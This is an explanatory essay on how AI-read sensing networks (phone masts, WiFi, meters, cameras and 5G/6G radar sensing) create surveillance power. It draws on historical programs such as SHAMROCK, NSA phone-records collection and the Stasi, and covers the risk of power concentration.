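# AI-run sensing infrastructure and the concentration of surveillance power

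## What sensing infrastructure is and what it takes to monitor a population

Sensing infrastructure consists of networks that companies and governments built to deliver a service or for security, and whose equipment also records where people are, how they move or what they do. Examples include mobile masts, WiFi routers, electricity meters and street cameras. For a long time most of these records went unread, because reading them took hours of human work. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do much of that work. Surveillance power is the ability to find out what chosen people, or a whole population, are doing and to act on it. The use of AI to read these records raises the questions of who gains that power and whether a small group could use it to take control of a country and keep it.

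### Sensors built to watch and sensors built for something else

Towns install street cameras and plate readers for surveillance. Plate readers are cameras that record each passing vehicle's license plate with the time and place. Mobile masts are built to carry calls and data, but the operator must know which mast a phone is near to connect a call, so the service also produces a rough record of the owner's movements. Electricity meters measure consumption for billing, but their readings also rise when somebody comes home.

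Sensors tend to pick up more than their owners need, partly for engineering reasons. *Big Data and Privacy* (2014), a report by the US president's council of scientific advisers (PCAST), separates data that are "born digital", such as an email or a card payment, from data that are "born analog", which a sensor takes from the physical world. A programmer decides what goes into a born-digital record, so any excess is a choice, and outsiders can spot it. For example, US regulators issued a complaint over a flashlight app with more than 50 million downloads that sent its vendor the phone's location each time the light went on. A camera or radio receiver, by contrast, has to capture the surrounding noise along with the wanted signal, precisely enough for software to separate them in the worst conditions, so it collects extra information before anyone has thought of a use for it. Manufacturers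 also reuse cheap standard parts, so a television that only needs to detect whether anyone is in the room may end up with a full video camera.

Sensing equipment is valuable for its intended uses. Meter readings let a utility bill customers for what they used and find faults after a storm. Radar helps keep aircraft apart and can warn an airport of a stray drone. Some cities use networks of microphones to locate gunfire, and police have solved robberies and murders with phone records and license plate readers. Any sensible argument about the dangers has to account for these benefits, because people would install most of this equipment again for the same reasons.

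### Six steps from a sensor to power

A sensor by itself gives nobody power over anyone. Six things have to happen:

1. A sensor records something, such as a location, a plate or a meter reading.
2. Someone ties the record to a person, through an account, a vehicle register, a face or a document.
3. An operator stores the record instead of discarding it.
4. Software or a human analyst works out what the record means.
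5. Someone with access searches the results for a person, a place or a pattern.
6. Someone acts on the answer, for instance by making an arrest.

The sequence adapts a model of electronic eavesdropping in the National Research Council's *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015), a report US intelligence officials requested after Edward Snowden's disclosures about the National Security Agency (NSA). In that model, the agency extracts data from a signal, filters them, stores what it wants, analyses the stored data by querying them, and passes the results to officials who may then act. Here, tying the record to a person is a separate step because a camera image of a pedestrian comes with no identifier, whereas a phone call comes with a number.

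On May 20, 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Police learned little from witnesses and video except that he had seemed to be talking on a cell phone. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a Google service called Location History was recording the location of its users' phones about every two minutes, to within some 20 meters, using GPS, WiFi, Bluetooth and cell towers. That is about 720 points a day for each phone, compared with an average of 101 in the cell tower records that phone companies keep. Google kept all of the Location History data in one central store.

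Twenty-five days after the robbery, the police applied for a geofence warrant, an order to hand over data on every phone inside a given area at a given time. The warrant covered a circle with a 150-meter radius, from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after. Google first supplied the tracks without names. Officers picked the ones that interested them, received two hours of movements for those, narrowed the list again, and then received three identities. A federal grand jury charged one of the three, Okello Chatrie.

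The order of the steps can vary. In this case, the police learned the names almost last, although each track had belonged to a Google account from the start. Leaving out a step matters more than changing the order. If Google had deleted its data after a week, the warrant would have produced nothing.

### One person's day

At half past six on a Tuesday morning, Ines Kowal, an invented hospital pharmacist, showers and boils a kettle, and her electricity meter records the rise in use. The supplier knows whose meter it is and keeps the reading for the bill. But nobody has analysed the reading with load disaggregation, the technique of working out from a building's total use which appliances are on, so it shows only how much electricity she used.

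A woman drives to work over a bridge, where a plate reader stores her number plate at 7:42. To find her name, an officer would have to look up the plate in the vehicle register, and no officer has a reason to. Her phone also connects to a series of masts along the way, and the mobile operator files each connection under her account. The phone data is therefore already recorded, stored and linked to her identity, but nobody has analysed or searched it.

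At the hospital, her phone sends the WiFi routers beamforming feedback, unencrypted reports that describe how the radio signal reached the phone. People moving in the room disturb the signal, so the reports contain traces of their movement. The routers use the reports to aim their transmissions and then discard the reports, leaving no record for anyone to examine later.

In the evening she leaves the phone in her car and walks to a meeting of tenants who are planning a rent strike. A street camera films her, but the city has no face recognition, so the recording shows only a woman in a gray coat, and the city overwrites it after a month. Integrated sensing and communication (ISAC) uses a mobile network's own radio signals as radar. If the network also had ISAC, it might detect a person climbing the steps of the hall even though she carries no phone, but it would still not identify her.

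Each of these operators knows very little about Ines Kowal's evening, but their combined records show a car parked two streets from the hall, a phone lying still inside it, a figure walking from the car to the hall, and a flat where electricity use stayed level until ten. Linking records from different sources to the same person is called data fusion. PCAST points out that the privacy problem comes from combining streams that may each be entirely proper, and that face recognition that makes many errors alone could become nearly perfect at tracking people once combined with phone signals, purchases and plate readings. Even tiny data sets can be revealing when combined. In an invented table of call records published by the National Research Council, one line consists of two phone numbers, a time shortly after ten at night and a length of three minutes. Looking up the numbers in a phone directory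 shows that somebody was ordering a pizza.

Even when the file on the tenants' meeting is complete, someone who can act on it still has to read it. If the landlord cannot see the file and the police have no power to punish a rent strike, this last step is missing, and it may be the step that matters most for Kowal.

### Collecting data and being able to use them

The plate reader stored the plate of every car that crossed the bridge that morning, although almost none of the drivers interested the police. This is bulk collection, which records everyone within reach, whereas targeted collection records only chosen suspects. The National Research Council calls collection bulk if a significant portion of the data has nothing to do with current targets, whatever the size of the database. The committee conceded that "significant" is vague and that there is no sharp boundary between bulk and targeted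 collection. It still preferred its definition to the one in a 2014 presidential directive, which counted collection as bulk only if the agency used no selection term. Under the directive, a filter as broad as "Syria" would have made the collection targeted.

Experts also disagree about when collection happens. The committee counted data as collected only once the government stores them for more than a few hours, because modern networks mix everyone's traffic on the same channel and a machine has to sift all of it to find anything. Others hold that the intrusion occurs at the moment of capture, whatever happens afterwards. The storage test is useful for sensing infrastructure because it distinguishes the hospital's routers from the plate reader on the bridge. Its weakness is that an operator can later start storing data it now discards, perhaps just by changing settings.

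Agencies want bulk records so that they can investigate a new suspect's past. They can examine earlier events only if someone recorded them at the time, and the National Research Council concluded that no software can fully replace bulk collection for this purpose. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Spying*, adds that stored data allow surveillance without a named target. One of his examples is a search for all pairs of phones that moved toward each other, switched off, and came back on an hour later moving apart, which would suggest a secret meeting. An archive can also become more valuable with age, because the methods for analyzing it may not exist when the data are collected.

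The committee found that rules on queries are often strict enough that people examine very little of the data agencies collect in bulk, and it suggested controlling how data is used as an alternative to controlling its collection. Such rules protect people as long as they stay in place and agencies follow them. A shortage of people to listen to conversations and make sense of them has also limited surveillance. Schneier expects AI to remove that limit, because software can summarize and sort millions of conversations.

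### Why the number of sensors is a poor measure

On December 13, 2025, a gunman killed two students and wounded nine other people at Brown University in Providence, Rhode Island, then walked off into the neighborhood. Brown had 1,200 cameras on campus, WBUR (2025) reported, but in the videos authorities released from nearby streets, the man always wore a mask or had his head turned. *How the ‘Reddit Detective Agency’ and surveillance technology helped find the suspect* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that the newest AI surveillance was of little use early in the search. The suspect carried a hard-to-trace phone and switched the license plates on his rental cars. The city's Flock Safety plate readers could not search for a man on foot.

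The police had no link between the images and a person until a local man who had run into the suspect before the attack wrote on Reddit that they should look into a gray Nissan, possibly a rental. Fortune (2025), citing the police affidavit, reported that investigators had not connected any vehicle to the shooter before then. The tip let them search for the car in a network of more than 70 street cameras, which had recorded it 14 times, starting nearly two weeks before the shooting. The sightings helped lead them to the rental company, and CBS News reported that the rental agreement gave the suspect's real name. They found him dead in New Hampshire on December 18. New Hampshire had no plate images to provide because it restricts how long police may keep them.

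Providence had the same cameras before and after the tip, so counting them would not have shown what the tip changed. The cameras still mattered, since the tip might have led nowhere without their sightings.

Surveillance power can also fall while the sensors stay in place. In July 2025 Google moved Location History from its own servers to users' devices, and it told the Supreme Court that it can no longer answer geofence warrants for those data. The phones still log locations, but the move removed a control point, a place in a system where someone can read, search, redirect or switch off the data. In *Control point analysis*, the computer scientist David Clark developed this idea for the internet by asking which actors directly control how a network works and who can pressure them. Much the same question applies to a sensing network, and answering it usually reveals more about surveillance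 power than mapping the equipment does.

Unlike either American case, the Chinese authorities' Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang covers the whole sequence. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, by Barez, Friend and colleagues, describes how the platform combines data from cameras, WiFi and police checkpoints and flags people as risky based on their behavior. The state that runs the sensors also runs the analysis and commands the police. Brookings' *How AI can enable public surveillance* (2025) also traces the danger in the United States to a combination of factors, namely digital technology, computing power, poorly secured data, data brokers and a risky political climate.

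### Function creep, power concentration and entrenchment

Over time, systems also come to be used for purposes other than those for which they were approved, which is called function creep. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it more strictly as a change that transforms a system's proper function and is open to challenge because it happens too gradually for people to notice. Google's Location History comes close to meeting this definition. Google offered it as a travel diary and a help with the daily commute. The company received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, while most users had no idea that the police could ask for their data. It remains uncertain how often such warrants solve a crime, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted.

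The largest worry is who will end up controlling such systems. Power concentration means that a small group gains largely unchecked power over everyone else. *Extreme power concentration*, an analysis by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes the extreme case as a handful of people making all the important decisions about the future. Their power would last if they became entrenched, meaning very hard to remove by election, protest, defection or coup. 80,000 Hours argues that if machines did all the economic and military work, rulers would have no need to fear strikes or uprisings. It does not consider this outcome inevitable, partly because most people who are powerful today would also lose by it. Surveillance matters earlier, while rulers still depend on other people, because those who would join a protest or coup must find one another before the government finds them.

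## How earlier surveillance systems were built and what limited them

Governments collected private messages on a large scale long before computers could read them. For much of the twentieth century, US officials obtained copies of telegrams from the telegraph companies, and they later obtained Americans' phone records. East Germany relied on a vast secret police force, the Stasi, and its informants. All of these systems eventually ended, so their histories give some evidence of what limits surveillance power. They only partly support the common explanation that the limit is a shortage of human labor.

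### Telegrams and the Black Chamber

During the First World War, US censorship laws gave the State Department access to every message that the telegraph and cable companies carried. An Army office under Herbert Yardley tried to decode the suspicious ones. At its peak in November 1918, the office had 151 people, 109 of them typists and stenographers, according to *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, an NSA history.

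After the war Yardley persuaded the War and State Departments to keep the office going, now mainly to read foreign diplomats' telegrams. It moved to a New York townhouse in 1919 and later became famous as the Black Chamber. It depended on Western Union, Postal Telegraph and possibly other companies to supply the telegrams. The plan called for a staff of 50, but budget cuts left it with only about 16 in the early days. Even so, in December 1921, during naval disarmament talks in Washington, the office decoded a message allowing Japan's delegates, who had been demanding a fleet seven-tenths the size of the American one, to accept three-fifths if pressed. The Americans kept pressing and got the lower ratio about a week later.

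Cuts in 1924 left the Black Chamber with six people, and the telegraph companies apparently became more and more reluctant to hand over copies of telegrams. The State Department provided the overwhelming majority of the budget, according to NSA's *Herbert Hoover, the Black Chamber, and Food*, and when it withdrew its money in 1929, the office closed. The usual explanation is that the new secretary of state, Henry Stimson, thought it unethical to read other people's mail, but Yardley came to believe that President Hoover had given the order. The public learned of the office's work only after it closed, from a book by Yardley.

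### Project SHAMROCK

Censorship during the Second World War again gave the government access to telegrams. In August 1945 the Army sent two representatives to New York to ask the three main carriers to keep handing over foreign governments' messages in peacetime. The arrangement became Project SHAMROCK, which the NSA inherited in 1952. The fullest account is the Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, published in 1976 after a Senate investigation led by Frank Church.

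An official at ITT refused outright. Western Union agreed to take part unless the attorney general ruled the program illegal. The Army men then went back to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company holding out. ITT's president gave in, and RCA also joined. The companies' lawyers had all advised against taking part, but the executives were willing to ignore them if the attorney general would protect the companies. In 1947 Defense Secretary James Forrestal gave ITT and RCA an assurance in the president's name, but warned that it could not bind his successors. The next year he quietly sought a change in the law. A Senate committee approved it, but the Defense Department did not want the matter discussed on the Senate floor, and the bill went no further. The companies asked for assurances again in 1949, apparently for the last time.

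RCA and ITT handed over nearly all their international telegrams, while Western Union supplied only certain foreign traffic. For almost two decades, this was more than anyone could read. A former NSA official remembered "miles and miles and miles of punched tape". People sorted the messages by hand to find those of foreign governments, and several witnesses told the committee that the volume would probably have ruled out selecting telegrams by content. Then RCA began storing its messages on magnetic tape, and by 1964 the NSA could sort them electronically against its selection criteria, which included lists of names.

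Other agencies supplied the names for these "watch lists". At first the lists covered Americans' travel to Cuba and threats to the president. From 1967 they also covered people active in the civil rights and antiwar movements, on the theory that foreigners might be influencing them. *Unlucky SHAMROCK*, Snider's memoir of investigating the program for the committee, puts the number of US citizens on the list in 1973 at 600. Snider also recalls an NSA briefer assuring him that nobody looked at Americans' telegrams: "We're too busy just keeping up with the real stuff." This may well have been true for most customers, but it did not protect anyone on the list.

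### What the Church Committee found

Investigators came across SHAMROCK almost by accident. Snider and a colleague had spent weeks interviewing NSA retirees, but the most serious complaints they heard were about parking spaces and false time sheets. In May 1975 the committee received a roughly 800-page compilation of possible CIA abuses, which mentioned an office in New York where the NSA copied telegrams. The NSA put off explaining the office until *The New York Times* reported in August that the agency was eavesdropping on Americans' international communications. By then the defense secretary had shut SHAMROCK down because, according to the NSA, it no longer produced much of value and the risk of exposure had grown. In November the committee voted to publish its report and name the companies, over President Ford's objections.

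The Church Committee also found that the NSA had listened to phone calls. In 1970 the federal narcotics bureau wanted to monitor drug deals arranged from a few public phone booths in New York, which it believed it could not legally tap. It turned to the NSA, which monitored the international circuits instead and so gained access to calls routed through New York from cities all over the country. The NSA also kept files on about 75,000 Americans, often only because an intercepted message mentioned them. The committee concluded that the agency had a legitimate foreign intelligence purpose for creating them. But for at least 13 years CIA employees searched the files without NSA supervision, and one remembered looking up civil rights and antiwar leaders.

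The committee wanted to preserve the NSA's technical capability for defense, but warned that it "could be turned against the American people, at great cost to liberty". Church had gone further in a television interview in August 1975. He said that if a dictator ever took charge of the United States, the technology could make resistance impossible, because the government could learn of even the most careful attempt to organize against it. The committee had found no plan to use the technology that way. Democracy Now! credits the investigation with leading Congress to pass the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which set up a secret court to approve foreign intelligence surveillance.

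### Phone records under Section 215

More than two decades later Snider, by then the CIA's inspector general, wrote that the experience had made the NSA especially scrupulous with Americans' communications. Within a few years, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the agency to collect Americans' phone records in bulk without asking the surveillance court. In May 2006 the government brought the program under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records with the court's approval if there were reasonable grounds to believe they were relevant to an authorized terrorism investigation.

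Investigators ordinarily call a record relevant if it has some connection to a suspect or an event. The government argued that everybody's phone records were relevant taken together, because analysts could discover a terrorist's unknown contacts only by searching the whole collection. The surveillance court accepted this argument in secret and kept renewing its orders, but it did not explain its reasoning on relevance in a full opinion until 2013.

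Under these orders, phone companies sent the NSA daily records of which numbers had called which, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The agency kept the records for five years. To search them, an analyst needed a reasonable suspicion that a starting number was linked to a terrorist group. The search could then extend three steps, to the number's contacts, their contacts, and those people's contacts. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, calculated that if each number has 75 new contacts, the first step yields 75 numbers, the second 5,625 and the third more than 420,000. The NSA used fewer than 300 starting numbers in 2012, and only 22 people at the agency could approve one.

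On June 5, 2013, *The Guardian* published one of the secret orders, which NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. It was addressed to a Verizon subsidiary whose customers included the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The ACLU could now show that the government had collected its records, and it sued within days. In early 2014 the oversight board reported that it had found no case in which the program made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled in the ACLU's case that the government's reading of "relevant" was "unprecedented and unwarranted". The judges did not decide whether the program also violated the Constitution.

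Congress passed the USA Freedom Act in June 2015, and the NSA stopped collecting phone records in bulk that November. The phone companies now kept the records, and the NSA had to request them with a specific search term, such as a phone number. The agency could still collect the records of large numbers of people. In 2017 it had 40 targets under the new system and received more than 534 million call records, including duplicates. It suspended the program in early 2019, after technical problems had caused it to receive records it had no right to.

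### From service network to surveillance system

In all of the American cases, the government used networks that telegraph and phone companies had already built for paying customers. The companies kept a copy of each message or a record of each call as part of running their business. A few firms also handled most of the traffic, so in 1945 two Army representatives were able to arrange access to most of the country's international telegrams in a few days by visiting three companies.

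The companies cooperated in secret, which kept customers from objecting, and often the firms' own managers did not know. According to NSA documents obtained by the Church Committee, a vice president of Western Union International noticed a microfilm machine in the transmission room in February 1968, and the company's president told his staff to find out whose it was. The NSA courier replied that he was from the Defense Department and did not know the basis for the arrangement. The company kept supplying the NSA with messages sent to one foreign country until 1972. None of the three carriers seems to have asked whether the NSA was reading its American customers' telegrams.

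The pressure on companies to cooperate has changed. The Army appealed to patriotism and to the fear of being the only company not cooperating, while the phone companies received court orders they could not disclose. The surveillance court noted in 2013 that no company had ever challenged one of the bulk orders. Modern phone networks even have wiretap functions built into their equipment.

SHAMROCK expanded through function creep. It began as a program to read foreign governments' coded telegrams and became a way to follow American protesters. The change required no new agreement, only another list of names, because the companies were already handing over everything. The phone-records program fits this part of the pattern less well. The government repurposed billing records that companies had created for their own use, but it said from the start that it wanted them for counterterrorism.

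### The Stasi's labor force

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, was a surveillance organization from the beginning and did not have to persuade private firms to cooperate. It opened mail and tapped phones, but it relied above all on people. Gieseke, in *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*, a volume of the Stasi archive's handbook, puts its full-time staff at 91,015 on October 31, 1989. East Germany had about 16.4 million inhabitants, so the Stasi had about one full-time employee for every 180 of them.

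This often-cited ratio overstates how closely people were watched. About half the staff did operational work, even on a broad definition that includes managers and passport control, and 22 percent were on guard duty. The ministry classed only about 15 percent as "political-operational" staff, or roughly one for every 1,200 inhabitants. It made up for their small number with informants, of whom there were about 189,000 in 1989, including 173,000 who worked for the domestic units, according to Stasi-Mediathek, the archive's online collection. Bruce, in *The Stasi at Home and Abroad* (2014), calculates that about one adult in 50 worked for the Stasi as an employee or informant, although more than a third of the informants only lent their homes for secret meetings or reported on society in general terms.

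Bruce also examined one rural district, Perleberg, with some 90,000 people and more than 600 informants. He counts 18 operational officers in one passage and 24 in another, so each was responsible for roughly 3,750 to 5,000 inhabitants. In 1984 the officers held 2,430 meetings with informants, about seven a day, and the informants wrote more than 5,000 reports. Officers won promotions and bonuses partly for the number of their informants and meetings, so much of this activity may have had little value as intelligence. At least 40 percent of the district's monitoring operations in the late 1980s began with opened mail or with tips from "contact persons", such as school principals, landlords and factory managers, who were not registered informants.

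The Stasi's staff more than doubled between 1968 and 1982, when relations with the West were mostly improving. Gieseke concludes that only the limited supply of people and materials seems to have slowed this growth, and only to a limited degree. In 1983 Erich Mielke, the minister who ran the Stasi, ordered a near freeze on new posts, citing economic pressure and a coming shortage of young recruits. Annual growth fell from about 4 percent to under 2 percent, but staff numbers kept rising until 1987.

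None of this saved the regime. In the autumn of 1989 a mass movement arose in a previously quiet population, and one of its three main demands was an end to Stasi surveillance. The Soviet Union had also withdrawn its support. Researchers still disagree about whether the Stasi's size was a sign of strength or weakness. Other studies have tried to measure the Stasi's effects on the people it watched.

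### Which limits held

The best evidence that labor was a limit comes from SHAMROCK before 1964, when the NSA had most of the telegrams but could not search them by content. The Stasi also needed an enormous staff to watch a small country. But labor mainly limited how many people a government could watch at once. The Black Chamber read the messages of some 35 or 40 countries with a staff small enough to fit in one room, and the volume of other people's messages did not protect a person whose name was on an NSA watch list.

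A government can also rely on the public to do much of its surveillance unpaid. Before the war, the Gestapo had only about 7,000 employees for a population more than three times East Germany's, or fewer than one for every 7,000 inhabitants. Many Germans denounced their neighbors unprompted. Bruce notes that most people never did so, and that denouncers often acted out of personal spite, but there were enough of them to make a small police force dangerous. The need for labor therefore limits surveillance less where a regime has popular support, or where people can use the police to pursue personal grudges.

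The form of storage mattered more than its capacity, as SHAMROCK's switch to magnetic tape shows. By the time of the phone-records program, the NSA could keep five years of the country's call records and search them with a small group of analysts. Labor and storage no longer limited surveillance, and the cost of machine analysis has since become more useful to measure than either.

Courts and legislatures usually imposed limits only after a program became public. The chairmen of both congressional judiciary committees learned of the telegraph arrangement in 1948, but it continued for another 27 years. The surveillance court approved the phone-records program. Congress acted in both cases once the public knew, and the leaked phone-records order gave the ACLU the evidence it needed to go to court. Government lawyers sometimes acted sooner. In 1973 the Justice Department discovered the watch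 lists while checking for wiretaps for a criminal prosecution, and told the NSA that their legality was questionable. The NSA ended them that fall, two years before the public hearings.

A surveillance system that needs fewer people is easier to keep secret, because anyone who works on it might reveal it. In 1945 the telegraph executives feared their employees' union almost as much as the law, because the union often reported even minor violations of the communications rules. RCA refused to let its workers sort the messages, and the Army noted in 1946 that only two or three people in each company knew of the operation. At the NSA, one mid-level manager handled SHAMROCK for 18 years. Snowden later showed, however, that a single contractor can expose a secret program.

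## Mobile and WiFi networks that detect people by radio

Mobile networks locate phones to connect calls, but newer radio equipment can also detect people without phones by how their bodies reflect or disturb the signal. Mobile operators have so far tested this kind of sensing mostly on drones. Researchers using WiFi have told individual people apart by the way they walk, but only in a laboratory.

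### How a network locates a phone

A phone reports to the network whenever it enters a new tracking area, which is a group of neighboring cells. When a call comes in, the masts in that area broadcast a request for the phone, and its reply reveals which cell it is in. Most masts have three sets of antennas, each covering a third of the area around the mast, so the cell also shows the phone's rough direction from the mast.

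A mobile network can estimate how far a phone is from a mast by timing its signal. Radio waves take a microsecond to travel 300 meters, so a distant phone has to transmit slightly early for its signal to arrive on time. The mast sends each phone a correction called the timing advance, and in 4G each step corresponds to about 78 meters. For more exact positions, masts can broadcast a fixed pattern called the positioning reference signal. The phone measures when the patterns from several masts arrive, and the differences between the arrival times narrow down its position.

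Anyone can avoid all of this by leaving their phone at home. In *ISAC Privacy*, Günlü, Tomasin and colleagues (2026) warn that this would no longer work under integrated sensing and communication (ISAC), because a 6G network could sense anyone within its coverage.

### From an echo to a position

Integrated sensing and communication (ISAC) lets a mobile mast work as a radar. In *Evaluation of gNB Monostatic Sensing for UAV Use Case*, Blandino, Varshney and colleagues (2026) simulated the whole process at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for a single 5G mast and a few small drones. They used the positioning reference signal, which is already part of the 5G standard, as the radar pulse.

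The mast transmits the pattern and receives echoes from everything around it, including buildings, trees and cars. The receiver has a copy of the pattern, so software can calculate how the surroundings altered each frequency. The later an echo returns, the more its phase shifts from one frequency to the next, so a Fourier transform across the frequencies sorts the echoes by delay. Multiplying each delay by the speed of light and halving the result gives the distance to the object that reflected the signal.

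Most echoes come from stationary objects. The NIST team repeated the measurement 128 times, once a millisecond, and subtracted the average, which removes the echoes from buildings but would also remove those from a person standing still. A second Fourier transform, across the 128 repetitions, measures the Doppler shift, the small change in frequency when an object approaches or recedes. This gives the object's speed toward or away from the mast. Someone walking straight across the line of sight produces almost no Doppler shift, so subtracting the average can remove their echo too.

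The result is a grid of distances and speeds. The software reports a detection wherever the signal in one cell is much stronger than in the neighboring cells. Raising the threshold for a detection reduces false alarms but misses more real objects. The software finds an object's direction by comparing the echo across the 64 elements of the antenna panel, since an echo from one side reaches some elements slightly before others. Distance and direction give the object's position in three dimensions.

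In the simulation, the mast detected more than 70 percent of the drones with a false alarm rate below 5 percent. For 90 percent of the drones it detected, the position error was at most about 6 meters horizontally and 4 meters vertically.

A working system also has to link successive positions into a track and classify the object. Swinging legs and spinning rotors add small Doppler shifts, known as micro-Doppler, which an AI model can learn to recognize. In *From 5G-Advanced to 6G ISAC*, a presentation from the Swedish equipment maker Ericsson, Mollén (2026) points out that the mobile industry's standard simulation model leaves these signatures out. Simulations based on it are therefore of little use for judging how well a mast could distinguish a pedestrian from a cyclist.

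A mast that acts as a radar by itself has to receive while it transmits. An echo from 200 meters away comes back after 1.3 microseconds, but a single 5G symbol typically lasts about 33 microseconds, so the mast is still transmitting when the echo arrives, and its signal leaks into its own receiver. Mollén calls this interference severe. Engineers can avoid it by having one mast transmit and another receive, or by using phones as the transmitters or receivers. If they use phones, a subscriber's phone might help detect the people around its owner.

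### Why one mast cannot separate people in a crowd

How close together two objects can be before a radar merges them into one depends on the signal and the antenna:

- In distance, the limit is c/(2B), where c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth, the range of frequencies the signal covers.
- In speed, it is λ/(2T), where λ is the wavelength and T is how long the radar observes.
- In direction, it is the width of the beam, which in radians is about λ/D for an antenna of width D.

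A common 5G signal has 100 MHz of bandwidth at 3.5 GHz, where the wavelength is 8.6 centimeters. Its distance resolution is the speed of light divided by twice the bandwidth, or 1.5 meters. An antenna 0.7 meters wide produces a beam of about 7 degrees (0.12 radians), which is about 24 meters wide at a distance of 200 meters.

The mast therefore cannot separate people by position if they are in the same patch, 1.5 meters deep and 24 meters wide. In a crowd with two people per square meter, that patch would hold about 70. Measuring speed helps only a little, because in 128 milliseconds of observation the mast can separate speeds that differ by about a third of a meter per second, which is enough to pick out someone running but not one marcher among many.

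Higher frequencies make the beam narrower and usually come with more bandwidth. The table applies the same formulas to the same 0.7-meter antenna. The last two rows are illustrative settings for the higher frequencies that 6G researchers hope to use.

| Frequency and bandwidth | Distance resolution | Beam width at 200 m | Area of one patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 GHz, 100 MHz | 1.5 m | 24 m | 36 m² |
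| 7 GHz, 400 MHz | 0.38 m | 12 m | 4.5 m² |
| 28 GHz, 400 MHz | 0.38 m | 3 m | 1.1 m² |
| 140 GHz, 2 GHz | 0.08 m | 0.6 m | 0.05 m² |

At 28 GHz the patch is small enough to separate people on an ordinary sidewalk, though not in a dense crowd. But walls, leaves and human bodies block high frequencies much more than low ones, so an operator would need many more masts to cover the same area. Jain and Chen (2026), two engineers who have chaired groups that write the mobile standards, say in their briefing *3GPP Release 20* that it is unclear whether even 7 GHz can match the coverage of today's 3.5 GHz networks.

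Two masts that view a square from directions at right angles can locate a person more precisely than one, because each mast's precise distance measurement makes up for the other's vague direction. Their 1.5-meter bands cross in a patch about 1.5 meters on each side. When many people are present, the bands also cross at points where nobody is standing, and the software needs more masts to rule out these false detections.

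In *Multi-TRP Assisted UAV Detection in 3GPP 5G-Advanced ISAC Network*, Varshney, Blandino and colleagues (2026) simulated such cooperation with seven sites and 21 sets of antennas. A single mast can miss a drone that is behind a building or almost directly overhead. The team therefore combined reports from several sets of antennas and accepted a detection only if enough of them agreed. Requiring two gave the best balance, since a stricter rule rejected drones that few sets could detect. Continuous sensing took up 29 percent of transmission time, which the operator could otherwise use for paying customers. Updating once per second cut this to about 3.7 percent.

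Mollén reports even better results for a similar simulated network, which detected 96 percent of drones and located 90 percent to within 1.1 meters. Mollén calls these figures a best case, because the simulation ignored interference from neighboring masts and assumed that only the drones moved.

The masts shared the 100 MHz, and each used only 15 MHz at a time, which gives a distance resolution of 10 meters. They could still locate a single drone more accurately than that, because a radar can find the center of one blurred echo very precisely. Two drones close together may produce a single blur. Similarly, a person walking alone across an empty square would be easier to locate than one person in a crowd of demonstrators.

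### Three levels of sensed data

Günlü and colleagues sort what ISAC might reveal into three levels. The most basic is location and environment, including the places people visit, whom they meet, and the floor plan of a home. The second is behavior, such as whether a person is sitting or lying down, what gestures they make, and how they walk. The most sensitive is physiological data such as breathing and heart rate, which can count as health information under European law.

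Each level needs finer measurements than the one before. A walking person moves more than a meter per second, while the chest of someone breathing quietly moves only millimeters to about a centimeter. The uses that Günlü and colleagues give for the upper two levels are mostly indoors, such as monitoring people in their homes. A mast on a distant roof may not be able to do everything a router in the same room can.

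Even the lowest level can reveal a lot. A record of a figure walking from Ines Kowal's car to the tenants' meeting would count as location data, and it would help identify her without measuring her gait or pulse.

### Where the mobile standards stand

The Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), an alliance of standards bodies, writes the specifications for mobile networks and issues them in numbered releases. Release 19 added a common way to simulate radio echoes from drones, people, vehicles and factory robots. Release 20 has separate tracks for 5G-Advanced, an upgrade of 5G, and for early studies of 6G.

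The 5G-Advanced track is narrow. EURECOM's *Evaluation assumptions and performance evaluation for ISAC* (2026) quotes its objective, which is to evaluate how well a single mast detects drones. EURECOM notes in another submission that the study prioritizes the lower 5G frequencies and leaves out coordination between base stations. A draft of the study, 3GPP's *TR 38.765* (2026), suggests that operators might offer sensing as a service alongside communications.

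The 6G track is much broader, covering people and vehicles as well as drones, and six combinations of masts and phones as transmitters and receivers. But Jain and Chen said in April 2026 that the technical working groups had not started on sensing, and that it was unclear how the feature would make money for operators. 3GPP plans to finish its 6G radio study in June 2027. In March 2026, its chairs proposed completing the first 6G specifications by March 2029. Microwave Journal's *First 6G RAN Study Approved* reports that 3GPP has since approved a first report on 6G requirements, while the main radio study continues.

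In parallel, the European standards institute ETSI described 18 uses of sensing in April 2025, including emergency rescue and the detection of human motion. In February 2026 it published a design for 6G sensing systems, with functions for collecting measurements, charging customers and passing on results (ETSI, 2026). The design makes storing sensing data in the radio network optional, so not every operator would have an archive to search.

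Another ETSI report, on the risks, identifies 19 problems, 15 of them related to security and data protection, according to heise online's *6G becomes radar*. Criminals might misuse the signals to map a building or track someone inside it, and the network would detect people who own no device and have not consented. ETSI also expects AI to infer sensitive information from data that operators collected for other purposes.

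Mollén, of Ericsson, is more optimistic and argues that sensing protects privacy better than cameras do, listing crowd monitoring and protecting vulnerable road users among its uses. An echo from a 3.5 GHz mast does show less than a photograph. But people can see a camera and sometimes avoid it, while they cannot tell whether a mast is sensing them.

### Drones first, in China and Europe

On February 10, 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and four other government bodies issued guidelines for airspace below 300 meters. The guidelines require telecom operators to strengthen communication, navigation and surveillance there, according to Caixin's *Beijing Orders Telecom Overhaul to Track Drones in Lower Skies* (2026). An executive at an equipment maker told Caixin that the authorities planned to choose ten cities for pilot programs.

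The guidelines set a target of at least 90 percent mobile communication coverage of public low-altitude air routes by 2027. The target does not apply to radar-like sensing. The sensing part of the plan combines data from base stations, conventional radar, optical sensors and satellite navigation, according to *China to Achieve 90% Mobile Network Coverage for Low-Altitude Flight Routes* (Zhu, 2026). AI algorithms then identify each aircraft and track its path.

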